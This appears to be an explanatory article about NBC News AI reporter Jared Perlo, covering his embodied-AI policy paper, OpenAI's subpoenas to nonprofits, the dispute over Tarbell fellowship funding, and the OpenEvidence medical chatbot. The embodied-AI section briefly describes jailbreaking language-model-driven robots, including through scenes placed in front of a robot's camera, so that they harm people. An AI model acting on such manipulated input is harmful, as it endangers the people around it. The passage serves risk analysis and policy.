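# Jared Perlo's reporting on AI companies, policy and risk for NBC News

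## Perlo's path from AI policy research to NBC News, and the paper on robot risks

Jared Perlo covers artificial intelligence (AI) for NBC News, including OpenAI's legal demands to its critics, an AI tool that most US doctors use, AI regulation, harm from chatbots, and the contest with China over chips. Perlo moved into journalism from policy research, and in 2025 was lead author of a paper on why governments should act on embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world, such as a robot or a self-driving car. The paper is the fullest known statement of Perlo's policy views.

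### Career

Perlo's early work was in public health. The staff profile J-PAL's *Jared Perlo* lists COVID vaccination efforts in Boston, research on HIV/AIDS in India, and a job at the Global Fund, which pays for programs against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Perlo has degrees in the history of science from Harvard and Cambridge, and in economics from Barcelona. In 2022 Perlo joined J-PAL, the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research center at MIT that tests anti-poverty programs with randomized trials and brings the results to governments. Perlo worked on health and labor markets for its policy team. A later biography, Tech Policy Press' *Jared Perlo*, adds technology policy to those subjects.

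According to the same biography, Perlo was a senior policy analyst at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris nonprofit that does research, teaching and policy work on AI risk, and a winter fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization with an office in London. GovAI's summer and winter fellows spend three months researching a topic of their choice under a supervisor, and the organization looks for people who may make a career of AI governance, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2025* notice. Perlo's paper includes thanks to GovAI and CeSIA for making the project possible.

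Perlo much more likely moved to NBC News in September 2025 than in about 2024, the date some accounts give. The Washington Examiner reported in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical review of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced layoffs in October 2025. The Examiner did not name the fellow, so the date applies to Perlo only if Perlo was that fellow. The timing fits, though, because Tarbell's placements for that year began in September, and the paper on embodied AI, from the same month, still lists GovAI and CeSIA as Perlo's affiliations.

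The Tarbell Center is a nonprofit that trains journalists to cover AI and pays for their placements in newsrooms. The 2025 Tarbell Fellowship ran for 12 months. Fellows took a 10-week course in AI and journalism, attended a week-long summit in San Francisco, and then worked at a host newsroom from September 2025 to May 2026, on a stipend of up to $50,000. Tarbell was open to funding extensions of up to 24 months if both sides wanted one. The program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, by the Examiner's count. Stipends for the following round rose to $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows and $90,000 to $110,000 for senior ones, according to Roush (2026) in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*.

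The arrangement gives a newsroom a reporter at little or no cost to its own payroll, which matters in a year of layoffs, but it also raises the question of who picks the reporter. Tarbell advertised the 2025 round on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Many of the movement's members and donors prioritize AI risk. The notice described ideal applicants as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence." On its website, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, Tarbell promises to select fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." The two statements do not flatly conflict, since a person can worry about AI risk without belonging to any camp, but the notice would have drawn some applicants more than others. Tarbell says that once fellows are in place, an editorial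 firewall prevents the center and its donors from having a say in what they cover or how. That promise came under attack within weeks, over an NBC story about OpenAI.

### What the paper is about

Perlo wrote *Embodied AI* (2025) with Alexander Robey of Carnegie Mellon University, Fazl Barez of Oxford, the philosopher Luciano Floridi of Yale and Bologna, and Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute. A version without Floridi as an author appeared as *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (2025) in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Papers in that track present arguments rather than experiments. The views in both versions are joint, so no passage can be attributed to Perlo alone.

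The authors describe embodied AI as combining features of two older technologies. It has a body, as a factory arm does, along with autonomy and reasoning, which factory arms mostly lack and chatbots that carry out tasks have to some degree. The authors think embodied AI is close to a jump in ability because of vision-language-action models, which take in images and words and predict a robot's next movement the way a language model predicts the next word. They admit that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing and that engineers have studied robot safety for decades, but they see "an alarming policy vacuum."

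### Four kinds of risk

The paper discusses physical harm first and presents the most evidence for it. Some of this harm is deliberate. Researchers have shown that robots running on language models can be vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model drops its safety rules. A jailbroken robot could collide with a person or detonate an explosive, not just produce forbidden text as a chatbot would. Attackers might also jailbreak a vision-language-action model by placing a scene in front of its camera instead of writing a prompt. Other harm is accidental. A humanoid robot might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict what will happen. Developers also train many robots in simulation, and behavior learned there often fails to carry over to the real world, a problem engineers call the reality gap.

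The informational risks are loss of privacy and misinformation. Unlike a fixed security camera, a household robot moves from room to room with cameras, microphones and touch sensors, and could record people who never agreed to it. Commercial robots have already disclosed proprietary information in response to simple prompts. The paper has less evidence for the misinformation risk. Language models do make things up, but the paper's example of a robot that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and repeatedly tells its American owners falsehoods while folding laundry is a guess about the future.

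The authors list labor displacement, inequality and the concentration of power as economic risks. If robots can do most physical work, their owners gain while those who must rent them fall behind. Employers who need fewer workers also have less reason to listen to them. The authors even raise the possibility of a coup aided by robots. Much of this depends on machines far more capable than those of 2025, and the authors say their list mixes existing, emerging and projected risks.

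The social category is the loosest. It covers bias (a peacekeeping robot that treats people differently by skin color), liability (a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ), and trust (a self-driving car that changes lanes for no reason its passengers can see). It also covers attachment to robots, which the authors expect to be stronger than attachment to chatbots because a robot is physically there, and "transformative effects," meaning broad changes such as the loss of skills that people hand over to machines. The authors acknowledge that the categories overlap and that power concentration could equally count as social.

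### Which risks the law already covers

The four groups contain 12 risks. Perlo and colleagues checked each one against US, UK and EU rules for three related technologies: classic robots, autonomous vehicles and virtual agents (AI that acts only in software). They graded coverage as high, as partial and in need of significant adjustment, or as seriously lacking.

| Group | Risk | Classic robots | Autonomous vehicles | Virtual agents |
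|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Purposeful or malicious harm | Partial or high | Partial or high | Partial or high |
| Physical | Accidental harm | Partial or high | Partial or high | Partial or high |
| Informational | Privacy violations | Partial or high | Partial or high | Partial or high |
| Informational | Misinformation | Partial or high | Lacking | Partial or high |
| Economic | Labor displacement | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking |
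| Economic | Socioeconomic inequality | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking |
| Economic | Power concentration | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking |
| Social | Bias and discrimination | Partial or high | Partial or high | Partial or high |
| Social | Accountability and liability | Partial or high | Partial or high | Partial or high |
| Social | Trust and transparency | Partial or high | Partial or high | Partial or high |
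| Social | Human-robot attachment | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking |
| Social | Transformative effects | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking |

Sixteen of the 36 cells get the lowest grade, and 15 of those belong to five risks: the three economic ones, attachment and transformative effects. Lawmakers have at least something to build on for the other risks. However, the grades are the authors' judgments, and they apply to the neighboring technologies. A rule that gets a good grade for classic robots might not work for a robot that learns and moves about freely.

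The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a legal entity, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, that takes on liability while the car drives itself. German law varies by level of automation. The human counts as the driver of a car that may ask for help, while the "keeper" of a more autonomous car is strictly liable for injuries. The authors like the British approach as a precedent, but they point out that it grew out of a long history of motoring law, which home-care robots lack. US rulemaking has also focused on cars. In 2026, the law firm Freshfields called the federal road safety agency's work on autonomous vehicles the most significant federal development for embodied AI.

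Besides the economic and social gaps, the authors find three practical ones. No process exists for certifying robots that can enter homes, shops and schools, there are few benchmarks for measuring whether these robots are safe, and the rules on monitoring them after sale are vague.

They illustrate the last of these with data retention. Suppose a company sells a care robot in the EU that counts as both machinery and a high-risk AI system. As the paper described the law in September 2025, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires the company to keep data about the robot's safety-related decisions for a year after collection, and the EU's AI Act requires it to keep such data for at least six months. The authors overstate the conflict when they call this guidance "contradictory," because a company that keeps the data for a year complies with both laws. Still, the laws set different periods for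 much the same records, and a manufacturer could easily read one and miss the other.

A better example of their point is another clause in the Machinery Regulation, which requires that it be "possible at all times to correct the machinery" to keep it safe. This is clear enough for a press or a conveyor belt. For an autonomous robot, it could mean that a person can override the robot in real time, or that the manufacturer can send it a software update. The clause also doesn't specify who should monitor the robot.

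### The five recommendations

The paper calls for more money for safety research, above all for benchmarks that test the whole chain from what a robot sees to what it does. National AI safety institutes could do some of that work, and regulators of industries such as health care or construction could do other parts.

They also want governments to require safety tests and certification before a robot reaches the public. Each robot would come with a "model card" describing how its makers trained it, how it scored on safety benchmarks and where they designed it to operate, and the law could then confine it to those settings. Requirements would rise with the risk, so a children's toy would face lighter tests than a driverless limousine. This is the most demanding of the five proposals, and a government that adopted it at once would have little to test against, because the authors describe the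 benchmarks it relies on as mostly missing. RAND, a US policy research organization, also wants early action on robotics and AI, but its researchers see no straightforward rule that would limit dangerous combinations of capabilities without hindering innovation. Perlo and his co-authors say only that certification should be "reasonably limited in scope," and leave the details to later work with engineers.

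Industry would write standards while legislation catches up. These would call for "black boxes" that record what a robot sensed in the minutes before an accident and, if possible, how it reasoned. The authors note that hackers could steal these recordings. The plan has an unresolved weakness, because the authors say earlier in the paper that voluntary standards have limited impact, and a standard can make black boxes compulsory only if a law or a large customer insists on it. Work on standards has gone ahead anyway. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, cites a Chinese standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence released in February 2026, which supports the authors' remark that China deserved more attention than they had given it. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) followed in June, and still has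 the word "pathway" in its subtitle, referring to future standards.

The authors ask who should pay when a fully autonomous robot hurts someone: the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the manufacturer. The question is harder to answer when a new AI model runs on an old robot body. They want lawmakers to name a responsible party in advance, as the UK did for cars. They also see a conflict with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious consequences for a person and gives that person the right to have a human intervene. In a physical confrontation with a robot, there may be no time for a human to do so. Lawmakers could ban robots from such situations or rewrite the article, but the authors don't choose between these options. Liability was still unsettled when AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has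 No Rulebook* described unclear product liability as perhaps the most consequential gap for home robots.

The last recommendation is to prepare for economic and social upheaval. Governments should draft aid programs for workers replaced by robots and decide now who would qualify, including how workers would prove that a robot took their job. The authors mention a universal basic income, guaranteed access to computing power, and taxes to counter the concentration of power. They also ask whether some areas of life should be closed to robots. They call the existing income and computing proposals "very sparse and abstract," but their own are not much more detailed, although their table shows the largest gaps in this area.

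### Would market pressure, hardware limits or safer models be enough?

Perlo and colleagues consider several reasons why new rules may be unnecessary. One is that buyers will reward safe robots, making safety a selling point as privacy is for Apple. They accept that good policy does not always mean more regulation. But they expect the money at stake to lead companies to release robots quickly and lobby against oversight, as they believe it does with AI software. That is plausible, but they give no evidence from the robot market.

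They concede more to the argument that hardware limits the risk. Short battery life, small onboard computers and limited joint movement hold back dangerous machines for now and give designers time to build safer ones. But the authors argue that this delay may not last, particularly if AI begins to design and test the hardware.

The authors agree that these dangers overlap considerably with those of language models, but they argue that making the models safe would not be enough to make the robots safe, because a body adds risks. A malfunction during surgery can kill a patient at once, a household robot is present all day, and a swarm can do harm on a scale that a single machine cannot. The authors also argue that safety depends on the particular product and the organization that runs it, as well as on the model inside.

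Some of their own evidence supports the skeptics. Robots inherit their language models' vulnerability to jailbreaking, so a model that resisted it would remove much of that risk. The glass of milk supports their side better, because a model could refuse every harmful request and still misjudge a tilted table. The reality gap also supports their side, because it depends on physics and training data. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing from within the AI safety community, similarly argue that the risks of advanced physical AI are distinct enough from those of language models to need separate research.

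## OpenAI's legal demands to its critics, and the dispute over who paid for the story

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. By December, there was also a dispute over the Tarbell money that supported the story's author. The Washington Examiner and *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor, identify that author only as NBC's Tarbell fellow. Perlo's beat and the timing of the move to NBC make Perlo the likely author, but the byline is unconfirmed.

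### The subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In a US federal lawsuit, a lawyer can send one to people outside the case without first asking a judge, and the recipient must comply or persuade the court to narrow or cancel it. OpenAI sent its subpoenas as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and later sued it. OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk in April (OpenAI, 2025), and the nonprofits received their subpoenas in the months before NBC's story.

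According to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), OpenAI suggested that the nonprofits had some connection to Musk. The nonprofits said OpenAI's legal demands were far too broad and looked like intimidation. The critics in the story included the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, and the San Francisco Foundation. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, gave NBC a reason for its criticism that was unrelated to Musk. She said OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose, which made it in effect one of the largest nonprofits in history and a natural concern for a foundation that works on philanthropy.

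Five days before NBC's story, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, accused OpenAI on X of using intimidation to undermine SB 53 while California legislators were still debating it. The bill concerned transparency at the most advanced AI developers. OpenAI had served two subpoenas in early August, one on Encode, which has three full-time employees, and one on Calvin personally, Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* for the news site Puck. Calvin said the Musk case was a pretext, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in that case.

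Both sides agree that OpenAI sent the subpoenas but disagree about why, and the best evidence of its motive is what it asked for. A request for records of payments from Musk would fit Kwon's explanation, while a request for everything a group had written about a state bill would fit Calvin's, because it would be much harder to connect to the lawsuit. Whatever the motive, even a legitimate subpoena burdens a group of three people with work and legal fees that a company of OpenAI's size would hardly notice.

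Commentators who follow AI safety mostly took the nonprofits' side. In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz called the Musk case a pretext for legal attacks on supporters of SB 53 and quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the tactic. Adler was guessing, and Mowshowitz had been attacking OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53 for more than a month, so the post is better evidence of how angry people were than of what OpenAI intended.

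### OpenAI's complaint and NBC's disclosure

According to Tani, OpenAI objected to Perlo's funding, not his reporting. Company representatives complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid him and that one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC then added a disclosure about the connection without announcing the change.

OpenAI was right about the missing disclosure. The story presented the institute as one of the groups OpenAI was trying to silence, so readers had good reason to want to know that the institute also funded the organization paying the reporter. NBC could have told them in one sentence on the day of publication. But the omission did not make anything in the story false. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. His criticism is fair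 regarding the existence of the subpoenas, but overstated if "findings" includes the charge of intimidation, which Kwon had publicly rejected.

Tani's wording is also a little imprecise. The article calls the subpoenas "legal threats," although a subpoena demands information and does not threaten a lawsuit. It also credits NBC with breaking the news, although Fortune and Puck had already published Calvin's account. NBC's story showed that the subpoenas went well beyond one small group.

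The Examiner published its review of Tarbell between NBC's disclosure and Semafor's December 7 report. Tani points out that the review appeared around the time Semafor began asking about the fellowship. Tani hints at a coordinated effort by opponents of effective altruism but offers no evidence that OpenAI was involved in the review. OpenAI declined to comment on the fellowship or its complaint.

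The complaint also fitted into an existing political fight between accelerationists, who want AI developed quickly and with few restrictions, and people who want more safeguards, many of them effective altruists. Allies of the accelerationists had already made a similar complaint about Congress. In 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a group with close links to the foundation Open Philanthropy, was funding fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It is Tarbell's largest donor.

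### Who funds Tarbell

The Washington Examiner reported that the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had each given Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million. Tarbell received about $26 million from 2022 to autumn 2026, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants.

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
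| Jaan Tallinn, partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven smaller donors | $39,193 | 0.2% |

The total is incomplete. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists several donors missing from the database, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. The shares also cover the whole period, so the institute's share of the money Tarbell had received by October 2025 was probably larger than 0.6 percent.

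Even so, the institute is a minor donor, and it did not give its money for fellows' salaries. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes the $150,000 as support for Tarbell Grants, a separate program that pays established journalists for particular projects. This weakens the claim that the institute paid for a story about itself but doesn't refute it, because a donation to one program can free up money for another.

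NBC's disclosure therefore covered the most visible conflict of interest but left out a bigger one. Coefficient Giving supplies nearly nine-tenths of Tarbell's money. According to the Examiner, it has also funded the Future of Life Institute, and Tani describes Coefficient Giving as having ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Those facts would help a reader judge a Tarbell fellow's story about OpenAI more than the institute's $150,000 would. Tallinn's share also matters because he co-founded the institute.

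### Does the Examiner's review show bias?

The Washington Examiner looked at articles by the 16 fellows of 2025 and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It also listed stories on chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, insecure data, cheating, biased models, models that mislead their users, and data centers' energy use. It inferred from this that donors worried about AI were paying for coverage that amplified their worries.

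Inferring a slant requires a comparison group, and the review has none. If 40 percent of the fellows' stories dealt with safety or regulation, compared with 15 percent of stories by other AI reporters at the same outlets, that would suggest a slant. If both groups were at 40 percent, it would suggest only that safety and regulation were big stories in 2025. The Examiner also gave no percentages for the fellows, so readers can't make the comparison themselves.

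The list of topics is also too broad to point to effective altruists, whose view of AI is distinguished by the fear of catastrophe, such as a system that escapes human control. Many people who worry about biased models or data centers think that talk of extinction is a distraction. The Pulitzer Center, which runs a rival fellowship, is an example. Its article *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses technology companies of pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives." The center's nine fellows for 2026–27 will investigate data centers and other infrastructure, AI models that governments use to make decisions, and surveillance. A count like the Examiner's would probably find plenty of negative stories about AI from them too, even though their funder rejects the outlook the Examiner was trying to detect.

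The Examiner also mentioned research that suggests another explanation: negative headlines attract more readers, which gives every reporter a reason to write about harm, whoever pays the salary. Its best example of mixed coverage was the fellow at the South China Morning Post, who reported that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient and, a few days later, that flattering chatbots might damage mental health. The Examiner treated the second story as offsetting the first, but writing both could just as easily be ordinary work for a reporter on the AI beat.

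A better test would compare each fellow's stories with those of colleagues at the same outlet in the same months. Readers who did not know who wrote each story would grade its tone and choice of sources, and someone would count the corrections. Even a clear difference would not show whether Tarbell had changed the fellows or had picked people who already thought that way. Comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help distinguish between those explanations.

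Fortune and Puck both covered the subpoenas before NBC did, so it is hard to argue that the subpoenas became news only because of Tarbell's donors. This is a rough check that applies only to the NBC story, and it is somewhat weakened because Fortune had joined Tarbell's partner newsrooms by 2026.

### The firewall, and who chooses the reporters

Crosson's main defense, given to Tani, was that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles." People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, also said that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, though none would speak on the record. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the foundation has no part in coverage decisions. Neither Semafor nor the Examiner reported a case of Tarbell or a donor ordering, changing or stopping a story, and the Examiner acknowledged that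 fellows' work goes through the same fact-checking as everyone else's.

The more serious objection is that a donor can shape coverage by influencing who writes it, without interfering in any story. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, a hostile newsletter article by amuse on X, calls this "selection power" and suggests that Tarbell's grants amount to "a viewpoint purchased." The tone is conspiratorial, but the point is sound, and a firewall doesn't address it. A newsroom with one more reporter who takes AI risk seriously will run more stories about AI risk, even if nobody tells that reporter what to write.

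Tarbell's 2025 appeal to donors supports the objection better than the Examiner's review does. Its fundraising page on Manifund, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, listed journalists' skepticism about powerful AI and its risks among the reasons newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough. Tarbell wanted every major newsroom to have a team with "a deep understanding of the societal-scale risks that advanced AI could pose," and hoped reporters would hold companies to their voluntary safety commitments and recognize early warnings of danger. These are respectable aims for journalism, but they assume a view of AI that many people in the industry don't share. The Future of Life Institute was just as open that its grant was for reporting on "current & future harms from AI." By funding reporting on harms, the institute had some say in the subject, even if it never saw a draft.

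Several things limit the effect of this selection. Newsrooms also interview the candidates, so Tarbell cannot place a reporter whom the editors don't want. They can also end a placement without publishing any of the fellow's work, as Semafor did in 2025 after several weeks. Tarbell is fairly open about its money, and it refuses anonymous gifts of more than $10,000, according to its page on the donation site Every.org, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

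Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows had interviewed, wrote on the Manifund page that the fellows were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but had read the papers, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors. Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time and works in the field that its donors want covered, so this praise comes from a supporter. Still, others can check the fellows' accuracy, and neither the Examiner nor Semafor identified an error in a fellow's story.

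Tani praised the fellows' scoops, some of which were critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but suggested that editors think carefully before taking reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. A neutral judge was hard to find. Bajekal had been executive editor of Time, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows, and a media ethics specialist declined to comment to Tani because of ties to one of the organizations involved. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward."

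If Perlo was NBC's fellow, the selection argument has a concrete example. Perlo came to the newsroom from AI policy research and had just published an argument for new rules on robots. This background is evidence of a viewpoint, and also of knowledge that few new reporters have. Neither the Examiner nor Semafor mentioned Perlo's earlier career, although it bears on the story more directly than a small grant to a different Tarbell program.

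### Developments in 2026

Tarbell kept growing despite the criticism. It had planned to expand from 16 fellows to 20 in 2026, and by October of that year its partner newsrooms included NPR, CBS News and CNBC. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page now lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows, compared with a maximum of $50,000 in the 2025 round. Attacks on its funding also continued. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* focused more on party politics, describing Moskovitz as one of the largest donors to the Democrats.

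In October 2026, Tarbell promised to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). Its 2025 appeal had described only a $500,000 pilot. The money can pay for whole reporting teams, media ventures and series, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR will receive a separate $250,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). These grants raise a harder question about independence than fellowships do, because an editor can reassign a fellow who turns out to be biased, but a program that depends on a grant this large may have to consider whether the donor will renew it.

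In September 2026, Tarbell returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, a former executive who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

OpenAI has become a large funder of journalism. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced a program to support student journalists, working reporters and news organizations. Later that month it committed another $10 million to AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, half in cash and half in credits for its products, and it is the only funder of the new round, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*. These fellowships are only loosely comparable to Tarbell's, because they help newsrooms use AI, while Tarbell's pay reporters to cover AI companies. But the principle OpenAI raised with NBC also applies to OpenAI's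 own money, and a newsroom that takes that money should disclose it when reporting on the company.

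## The report on OpenEvidence, an AI tool used by most US doctors

In May 2026, Perlo reported for NBC News that about two-thirds of US doctors were using OpenEvidence, a free chatbot that answers medical questions and makes its money from drug advertising. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* names Perlo as the reporter, so this byline is certain. Perlo, who had once worked on health policy, attributed the usage figures to the company. A study from October suggests the company's count of doctors was too high.

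### How OpenEvidence answers a question

OpenEvidence released its app for doctors in 2024. Investors valued the company at $12 billion in January 2026. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the valuation had reached $15 billion by October. To sign up, a US doctor enters a National Provider Identifier, which the federal government issues to licensed providers. Other people can try the chatbot without an account.

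The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library of medical papers for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them, with links to the papers. The library holds about 35 million publications and includes the full text of the American Medical Association's 13 journals, according to EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence strikes content partnership deal with JAMA*. Paragi (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, a personal assessment for medical staff in Louisiana, also lists the *New England Journal of Medicine* back to 1990, Cochrane reviews and US cancer guidelines. Paragi writes that the system rejects any answer it can't link to a source. This protects doctors from invented references, but an answer can still misinterpret a real paper.

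Drug and medical-device companies pay for most of this through ads. The company told the New York Times that doctors see ads on 5% of their questions, during the roughly five seconds they wait for a reply. *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026) is the Miami Herald's reprint of that report. At 30 million questions a month, about 1.5 million come with ads. The space is valuable to drug companies because some of those doctors are choosing a treatment when they see an ad. According to Paragi, OpenEvidence has not published data on whether the ads affect what doctors prescribe.

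Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* gives an example of OpenEvidence's answers. The reporter had another chatbot write deliberately bad medical notes, then asked OpenEvidence to check them. The imaginary patient had a history of migraines, but this headache had started suddenly at the gym, spread to her neck and was the worst of her life. OpenEvidence replied that the notes underemphasized signs of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. It applied the Ottawa SAH Rule, a checklist of six warning signs, and found at least three. According to its answer, any one of them justified an urgent brain scan. It linked to *The Lancet* and two other sources. The answer is sound, since neck pain, onset during exertion and a sudden start are all on the checklist. But this is a textbook emergency, so a good answer is weak evidence of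 how well OpenEvidence handles rare diseases.

### How many doctors use it?

OpenEvidence told Perlo that about 650,000 US doctors, or 65%, used the tool, and that they used it in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. That is about two per doctor per working day. An "encounter" is probably a question to the chatbot rather than a patient, because the Times described the company's similar figure of 30 million a month as "questions and consultations".

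The number of doctors is harder to accept. In October, JAMA published a study of the platform's records from January 2024 to June 2026. It covered 952,008 verified US clinicians, of whom 556,200 were physicians, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Even over two and a half years, that is almost 100,000 fewer doctors than the company reported to NBC in the spring.

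The monthly figures support the same conclusion. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence had 703,265 monthly users by June, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants. If 650,000 of them were doctors, those two professions would have had only about 53,000 monthly users combined, although they made up over 40% of the clinicians in the study and asked the most questions per month.

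The company may have counted doctors whom the researchers left out, so the study doesn't prove the company's figure wrong. But three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and had no obvious reason to understate its audience. If 650,000 doctors are 65% of the profession, then 556,200 are about 56%. Most US doctors have still tried the tool, but probably not two-thirds of them.

Surveys give even lower numbers. Offcall, a career service for doctors, found in 2025 that 45% of 1,000 physicians used the app. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that nearly 40% of 1,692 physicians in early 2026 used any AI tool to summarize research and standards of care, which is OpenEvidence's main function. Use was growing fast, so timing explains some of the gap. Perlo was right to tell readers where the figures came from, but the story would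 have been stronger if it had defined a "user," since the word could cover both a doctor who asked one question in 2024 and one who asks two a day.

### What doctors valued and what worried them

Perlo interviewed practicing doctors and Anupam Jena, an internist at Massachusetts General Hospital who was analyzing 90 million of the questions doctors had sent. Jena said about 60% of them were about clinical decisions, such as what to prescribe for a patient with several conditions. In the published JAMA study, which Jena led, the share was 51.9%.

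Doctors like the chatbot mainly for its speed, because they can get a summary of the research while the patient is still in the room. Some also use it to test their own thinking. Ben Long, a self-described AI skeptic in Corinth, Mississippi, told the Times that it had gone from a reference tool to "a consultant, a thought partner."

Some of the providers Perlo interviewed said OpenEvidence occasionally got answers wrong or exaggerated them, particularly on rare conditions. Most of the doctors said they opened the linked papers only when an answer surprised them. This is reasonable for a busy person, but it means they won't catch errors that sound plausible. The habit looks riskier in light of the JAMA study, in which between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. A cardiologist who asks about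 a skin disease is less likely to notice an error.

Hospitals worried about privacy, and MaineHealth told its doctors not to enter protected health information. But in March, Mount Sinai in New York linked OpenEvidence to the record system that its 47,000 employees use, though the Times reported that the company got no access to patient data. According to Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, OpenEvidence announced a version for whole institutions in December that works with any record system, has no license or integration fees, and comes with the privacy contract that US law requires before a vendor handles patient records. Such a contract would remove much of the legal problem, but each hospital still has to decide how much data to share.

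The evidence on loss of skill is thinner. A midcareer doctor in Missouri, whom Perlo did not name, said students were already getting worse at telling signal from noise. That is one teacher's impression, but 88% of the physicians in the American Medical Association survey were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and those early in their careers were more concerned than the rest. Doctors within ten years of graduation were also the heaviest users of OpenEvidence, using it about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. Students may never build the skill in the first place, and according to Paragi, nobody has published a long-term study of trainees that could show whether this is happening.

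### The December accuracy study

Perlo cited an unpublished study from December 2025 in which OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45% of difficult medical questions correctly. This is probably the preprint that Paragi describes. The preprint's researchers used MedXpertQA, a set of questions drawn from specialty board exams, with ten possible answers each. Two physicians graded the responses by hand.

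OpenEvidence got at most 34% right overall, with results ranging from 22% on the skeletal system to 43% on muscles. DeepConsult, a slower mode of the same product that uses about 100 times as much computing power per question, got 41% right. Neither ever replied that it didn't know. On about 2% of the questions, OpenEvidence chose an answer that wasn't among the ten options. The preprint doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't tell how much of the result is due to chance.

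In 2025, the company had announced a score of 100% on the US medical licensing exam, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reported. Both results can be true because the licensing exam covers what every new doctor should know, while board exams test specialists. OpenEvidence also ran the licensing exam test itself, using publicly available questions that an AI model may have seen in training.

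Having ten answer options instead of five explains only a little of the gap. If the tool can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/10 = 0.34, so *k* is about 27%. With five options, the same *k* would give a score of about 41%. The rest of the gap must come mostly from harder questions, and perhaps from the tool's earlier exposure to the public ones.

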